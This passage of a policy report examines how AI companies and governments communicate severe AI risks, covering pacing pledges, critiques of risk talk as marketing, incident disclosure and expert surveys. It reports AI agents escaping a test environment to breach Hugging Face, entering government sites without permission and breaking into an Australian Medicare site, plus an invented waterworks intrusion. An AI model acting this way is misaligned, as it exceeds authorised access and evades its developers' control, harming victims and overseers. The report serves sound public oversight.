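| September | Require embedded evaluators at every leading AI company, help companies in democracies agree on standards and pace, and seek coordination with China | Admits embedded evaluators |
| November | Pass a law on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and delays training its next model by at least six weeks |

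Anthropic's 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 that its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe thing is to stop.

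Häggström supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach some critical level. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days, and probably less, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540 days. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, the 60 to 90 days he recommends could provide roughly the year he hoped for, unlike the 14 days his company adopted. He calls the 14 days an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen them.

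### How other AI companies describe the danger

OpenAI's position differs from Amodei's in substance as well as tone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say they must keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would let the limits rise over time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase.

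Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Altman and Brockman are less sure that good engineering is enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that, even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

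Google DeepMind's leaders stress different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder, said in September that AI's capabilities must not run ahead of safety and that Amodei's idea of slower releases was worth considering, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, called in July for a body to set standards for AI (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). But in October he told the Wall Street Journal that regulating something people don't yet fully understand is a mistake, because bad regulation does more harm than none. Hassabis's two statements are compatible if he wants testing standards before laws, but how worried he seems will depend heavily on which one people hear.

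Hassabis also said that the best way to ease public fear is for AI to cure serious diseases, according to another Chinese account, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). But Europeans' support for medical uses of genetic modification did not make them accept GM food. A cure found by AI could likewise make people grateful for medical AI without easing their fear of agents that escape their developers' control.

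Some of Google DeepMind's frankest writing appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which its researchers helped to start. In one essay there, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticise OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in how well people can follow its reasoning. According to the site, its essays should not be read as Google's official view. Researchers can therefore write candidly, but nobody can hold Google to what they write.

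Microsoft has described the danger mainly by saying what kind of AI it will not build. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, promised systems that stay within limits and serve people, and rejected the idea of a race to build unlimited ones.

### Is it marketing?

Kayser-Bril (2026) criticizes how AI companies talk about risk in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk about a much larger future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

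The evidence is mostly the timing of what people said and did. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning that AI could lead to human extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

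This sequence doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening, and Kayser-Bril says only that this was "perhaps" the motive. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, so we can infer little about them from its failure. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did not distract readers from present harms, but they did not study politicians, the group Kayser-Bril has in mind.

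In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would oblige rivals to adopt practices it already has, and that his concern gives way whenever it conflicts with commercial interests. In September, two months before Anthropic went public, Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

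We would expect a company trying to distract politicians to resist binding rules, and one seeking favourable rules to ask for them and try to make them lenient or exclusive. Anthropic has asked for rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, proposed that developers publish test results and regular risk reports, and The Decoder reports that the same framework would let the government block risky models.

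In November Amodei added that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies that obey such a law should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted one lenient national rule would not ask for either. Karpf's point still partly holds, because rules are less of a burden to a company that already follows them.

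The companies usually reply that someone will build powerful AI anyway. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, calls its position "a calculated bet" that developers who care about safety should be at the front of the field. Amodei adds that good practices spread through competition. When a safety practice leads new recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

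Every leading company can argue that the others would continue without it, and each company that continues strengthens that argument for the rest. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that even the best safety practices among these companies are still inadequate.

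### Telling sincerity from strategy

A warning alone is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted attention would issue it too. To use invented figures, suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90 per cent of sincere companies and 75 per cent of insincere ones would issue a warning, hearing one should raise the probability of sincerity from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75)). If 40 per cent of sincere companies and only 5 per cent of insincere ones would hold back a profitable model, seeing a company do so should raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05)). Listeners should therefore look for acts that an insincere company would avoid.

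Both leading American companies have done things that look expensive. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it announced another pause and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that this news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so a cynic could question OpenAI's motives.

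Anthropic says that its own delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Any company would want those problems fixed, whatever it thought about extinction. To judge how much these delays prove, outsiders would need to know how much each one reduced the company's revenue or its lead over competitors. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

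Giving up control is a better test than giving up money, because a company can recover from a six-week delay but cannot easily take back power it has given to someone else. Embedding evaluators in the company might count as giving up control. Karpf doubts it, pointing out that supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will sooner or later apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, and quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

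That complaint suggests checking whether evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes, and what happens to the evaluators afterwards. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Publication of that finding is a poor test, because it might please investors even though it would alarm safety researchers.

Listeners can also compare what a company says in public with what its staff say in private. Axios reported in November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the report. If many employees of any AI company did expect this, the public should hear it from the company rather than from a leak, as happened in Nevada.

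### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that an agent running on its models had gone rogue during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach* (2026) dates the breach to the week before. The story spread well beyond the technology press within a day. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) and Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) both relied on the company's statement.

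OpenAI published its full account five weeks later, on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report and a link to a separate investigation by METR. Early news reports had described a single agent, but in September Amodei, linking to METR's investigation, described a swarm of agents acting as a "fanatically devoted collective". By late September OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by entering government websites without permission.

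OpenAI did well to speak within days, take responsibility for its own models and publish an outside investigation alongside its own. The framework Anthropic proposed in June would require companies to report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and OpenAI's first statement came well within that limit.

But OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing the breach, because the victim was another company that could have disclosed it itself. A better test of candour would be an incident within OpenAI's own systems that nobody else would have noticed. The disclosure also did not settle whether OpenAI could be trusted. In *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, Washenko (2026) welcomed the transparency but would have preferred to be able to trust the people involved.

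After the incident at a rival company, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if this one had been its own. This is useful because the public needs to know whether an incident reflects one careless firm or a problem with the technology.

### What the evidence recommends

**AI companies should say who estimated each probability and on what basis.** Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI", roughly a system with the basic range of human mental abilities, at 50 per cent by 2028. His forecast is about capability rather than catastrophe, but it specifies an event and a date, and he can be held to it. Amodei's warning about the internet has a date but no probability, so readers cannot tell whether he thinks it 5 or 60 per cent likely. The support for giving numbers is by analogy with the experiments on uncertainty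 in official statistics.

**Companies should keep measurements apart from forecasts.** In Anthropic's surveys, its staff and the public disagreed mainly about the future, which is some direct evidence for separating them. A company that mixes the two asks people to accept its forecasts because of its test results. Scientists in Cumbria presented a forecast as if it were a measurement when they promised that a sheep ban would last three weeks. Amodei kept the two apart fairly well in September. He said that the damage so far was minimal before describing what he feared next, and he labeled those fears as his opinion.

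**Companies should report incidents promptly and say what is still unknown.** The only direct evidence about AI is the Engagious focus groups' response to the Hugging Face story, which concerns belief in the danger, not trust in OpenAI. The argument that prompt reporting protects trust relies on an analogy with the secrecy over Windscale and BSE, and on the trust asymmetry. A company that speaks within a week will often have an incomplete story, as OpenAI did, so it should say in its first statement when it expects to know more.

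**AI companies should let outsiders check what they say about risks, and give those outsiders some power.** Polls show that people trust independent experts more than AI companies, but they don't show which arrangement would earn that trust. The best guide is the analogy with nuclear waste, where some towns had their own advisers and the power to refuse a waste site. Anthropic's June framework would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the company, and a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from choosing a lenient one. An AI company could adopt much of this before any law required it, and promise to publish the evaluator's findings unedited.

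**AI companies should say what would make them stop.** Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Both conditions depend on what the company believes, so outsiders can't tell when they are met. A publicly observable threshold, such as a failure rate on a published test, would be much stronger. The evidence for this is an analogy with the nuclear waste company SKB, which withdrew from the Swedish municipalities that voted no.

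**Companies should name something that people can do.** This advice rests mostly on analogy with the health and climate experiments on efficacy. The direct evidence on AI is thinner, and comes from Johanna's hopeful article and the specific policies that Engagious tested. "Support AI safety" is too vague to act on, but a reader can ask a member of Congress to back a named bill. A company should also name rules that would bind it, because Karpf's readers will notice if the only action it suggests helps the company.

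With invented figures, a statement that followed this advice might read:

"In 400 tests last month, our newest model tried to get round its safeguards six times. An outside evaluator ran the tests and is publishing the results without needing our approval. Our safety team judges the chance that a model of this kind will cause a mass-casualty attack by 2030 to be 3 per cent. Other experts we asked gave figures from under 1 to 20 per cent. If the next model fails more than twelve of the same tests, we will stop training it. We want Congress to pass the bill that would let a public agency enforce that limit, and you can ask your representative to support it."

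A company's lawyers would object to parts of this, and none of the message tests described earlier included anything like it. It would also commit the company to something anyone could check. If the next model failed thirteen tests and training continued, the company would probably lose more trust than if it had never named a limit.

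## How should governments speak about severe AI risks?

A government can order an AI company to test a model, delay its release or pay for the harm it causes. So when officials warn of a danger, people will ask what the government is going to do about it. But most governments with an AI industry also want it to grow, which gives them a reason to play down the risks. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar conflict over BSE, because it was responsible for both the beef trade and beef safety.

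### What officials have said

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was worried about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind. Four days later he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put these fears in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. Grouping them this way invites his supporters to treat the subject as a test of loyalty, although in that week's Public First poll most of his voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI.

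Trump takes some of the danger seriously in other parts of his policy. In a June executive order, he asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the United States ahead (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

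On 29 September Trump signed an accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: companies should control what their models can do, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord is not law, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves.

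A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting in mid-October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents to the government, but members did not discuss new laws at the meeting.

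Trump has assured the public that "the robots will not be taking over", while his task force is asking scientists how to keep models under control. The two are compatible, since a model can escape its developers' control without taking over the world. But someone who hears both may not know how worried the government is.

The new official vocabulary adds to the confusion. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that far exceeds human abilities. An official who now says that super intelligence is safe may mean a chatbot in a tax office, while a scientist who says that nobody knows how to control superintelligence means that possible future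 AI.

Other official documents name the risks more consistently. The first International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts with the backing of some 30 countries, came out in January 2025. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced what the institute would work on. In July the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models.

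| Source | Severe risks named | How it handles uncertainty | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's remarks, September 2026 | Losing the AI race to China | Admits none about a takeover | Stay ahead |
| US accord and task force, September–October 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that act in unintended ways | Asks science advisers for a report | Voluntary controls, audits and incident reports |
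| UK government, February 2025 | Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, serious crime | Tests what models can do | Research and testing |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, manipulation, loss of control | Asks companies to estimate probability and severity | Companies that sign must reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Misuse, malfunctions including loss of control, wider effects on society | Sets out the range of expert opinion | None, since it only reviews evidence |

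The International AI Safety Report is the most open about disagreement. It reported that some experts thought loss of control in the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The governments' documents set out more action on the risks but give less information about how likely they are.

### Reporting disagreement among experts

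Governments have no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe to announce, whereas they can tell people how many smokers die of lung cancer. In September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, said a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". Constantin reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance at more than 10 per cent.

A University College London survey might seem to contradict them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that the survey "suggests not". The team asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

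These answers show what researchers think of first, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction may worry more about job losses, because those seem almost certain, and so would not count towards the 3.4 per cent. A researcher who worries most about extinction would count, even if they put its chance at one in a thousand.

Surveys that ask for probabilities give a very different impression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. A minister would be wrong to cite the London survey as evidence that 97 per cent of researchers see no serious danger.

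The London categories also do not match the definition of catastrophic AI risk used here. Another 4 per cent of answers concerned alignment and control, and someone who most feared an AI-designed virus would probably count under malicious use. The researchers answered by summer 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Karanam does not present the answers as predictions, but they give governments a good reason to discuss more than extinction.

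An official who reports a probability should say whom the researchers asked, what the question was and how much the answers varied. An average can hide disagreement. If five experts say 1 per cent and five say 19 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, which none of them gave as an answer. Inviting one optimist and one pessimist to a press conference can mislead in the opposite way, by leaving out the experts whose views fall in between.

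The government can then explain which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI disaster would cost £100 billion, and that an incident-reporting scheme costs £5 million and would prevent one such disaster in a hundred. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent expects the scheme to save £10 million (0.01 × 0.01 × £100 billion), and someone who puts it at 20 per cent expects it to save £200 million, so both should support it. They should disagree about a pause that costs £5 billion and would prevent half of such disasters, because the first person expects it to save £500 million and the second £10 billion. Ministers therefore need not settle the probability before they set up the reporting scheme, but they should make a public case for their estimate before they order the pause.

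### Does talk of catastrophe shift power?

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that warnings of catastrophe already affect power and policy, whether or not the catastrophe is plausible. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers often treated AI as a rival to humans, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

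Bareis and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. Critics thought such bills drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms and towards speculative threats. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to start from how society already uses and depends on AI, rather than from the worst imaginable outcome.

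SB 1047 does not fit well with the view that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies, because the bill would have given them new legal duties. California's governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues say that Trump's alliance with Elon Musk links existential-risk thinking to political power, but by September 2026 Trump was calling such fears a hoax. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their review does not cover evidence from later incidents.

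Dismissing the danger affects who holds power, too. If a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, Congress has little role. The fear of losing to China is also a forecast, and companies can use it to argue against regulation.

Still, the criticism gives governments good reason to be careful. A licence for frontier models could protect the companies that already have one, and officials could use an emergency to justify secrecy long after it ends. A minister who warns of catastrophe should publicly disclose who gave the advice and which companies would gain from the proposed rules. The minister should also say who is dealing with present harms, since a new programme can take staff from existing ones.

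### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and texts. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia, which runs the site, found the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

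Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was in New York on 23 September when he disclosed the breach. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a UN Security Council meeting in the city that the world needed accurate and rapid reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked at the meeting for a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, a government cannot tell whether it has more incidents than its neighbours or just counts them differently.

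Albanese spoke carefully in Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), saying that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information "at this stage" and were still finding out which other government systems it had affected. His deputy, Richard Marles, was more definite. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he said "the system itself has not been in any way compromised" and called the impact "relatively minor".

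Marles was probably right about the impact, since the site held statistics rather than patients' records. But OpenAI had said in its email that its model could make the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file on it. Most security experts would call that a compromise. If investigators had later found more damage, Albanese could have updated his statement, while Marles would have had to withdraw his.

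Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach and that an inquiry would consider criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). His complaint about the delay was fair, but Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) points out that the breach also exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences. The government needed to explain those gaps too, because officials who discuss only the company's mistakes leave others to reveal the government's.

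### Three statements about one incident

Now suppose, as an invented example, that an AI agent gets into the control system of a waterworks and changes a pump setting. An engineer notices and reverses it, and nobody falls ill. A minister could reassure people:

"There is no danger to the public. Engineers have fixed the problem, our water is safe, and AI in this country is under control."

This would probably calm many people for a day or two, but that is a guess, since some will worry more after hearing about it. There is better evidence about what happens if the statement turns out to be wrong. Cumbrian farmers stopped believing scientists who had been too certain, and Slovic's students reacted more strongly to bad news about a nuclear plant than to good news. The minister has also vouched for every AI system in the country, so one more incident would disprove the statement.

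Another minister might sound the alarm:

"AI has attacked our water supply. Next time thousands could die, and nobody can promise to stop it."

The statement would probably raise concern, as frightening articles about AI did in experiments, and many people would share it. But it includes no action they could take. If Witte's model applies, some would manage their fear by deciding that the minister was exaggerating. Others might stop drinking tap water even though it is safe. Both reactions are guesses, and the size of any political backlash is also uncertain.

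A third minister could give people the facts and the gaps in them:

"At 3.10 this morning an AI agent changed a pump setting at Northfield waterworks. An engineer reversed it 40 minutes later. Tests show that the water is safe to drink, and we know of no one who is ill. We do not yet know how the agent got in or whether it reached other plants. Every water company is checking its systems today. We will report again at 6 p.m. tomorrow, even if we have nothing new. By the end of the month, our AI institute will publish its view of whether this raises the chance of a more serious incident."

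This statement would probably worry people more at first than the reassuring one, because it says that other plants may be affected. The experiments on uncertainty suggest that saying exactly what is unknown reduces trust in the speaker only slightly, though none of them involved an emergency like this. Promising the next report at a fixed time may discourage rumours if officials deliver it on time, but this is also a guess.

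If investigators find the next day that the agent had reached three more plants, the first minister will have misled the public, and the second may treat the news as proof of an untested forecast. The third will already have told people this was possible.

### When to ask the public

Officials can ask the public before an emergency what level of risk is acceptable, which incidents companies must report, and who may order a model offline, because they cannot consult people during one. Australia has a good opportunity to do this, because its government may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. While ministers can still change the bill, a citizens' assembly could discuss how quickly a company must report a breach and what should happen if it doesn't. It could also discuss whether companies should build some kinds of AI at all, a question that the sponsors of AI forums have avoided.

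Before consulting the public, the government should say which decisions are open and which it has already made. It should name the minister who will reply, set a date for the reply before the bill reaches parliament, and promise a reason for each recommendation it rejects. It should not repeat Macron's promise to accept everything. If ministers have already made up their minds, they should explain the decision and not call this a consultation.

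### What to keep secret

Attackers would benefit from some information about AI risk, such as the details of an unrepaired server flaw or the steps by which a model helped design a weapon. Officials can withhold these details while still disclosing that an incident happened, how serious it was and who is responsible. In the Australian case, a few days of silence while engineers fixed the flaw would have been easy to defend. Any longer delay needed a separate reason, and not wanting to look slow would not have been a good one.

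In August the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but by 10 September it had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the exact test questions secret is defensible, because companies could train their models to pass them. But that does not justify hiding which dangers the tests cover, what counts as failure or what happens to a model that fails. Without these details, the public learns very little from being told that a model has passed.

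When a government withholds information, it should say what kind it is, why it is secret and when officials will reconsider. It could also let a few independent people with security clearance read the material and say publicly whether the secrecy is justified. No experiment has tested whether these steps would preserve trust in warnings about AI, so the advice relies on what happened when governments were caught hiding too much, as at Windscale. Officials should also expect their records to become public. Australia's minister for government services released the Medicare emails two months after the disclosure, including those in which staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.
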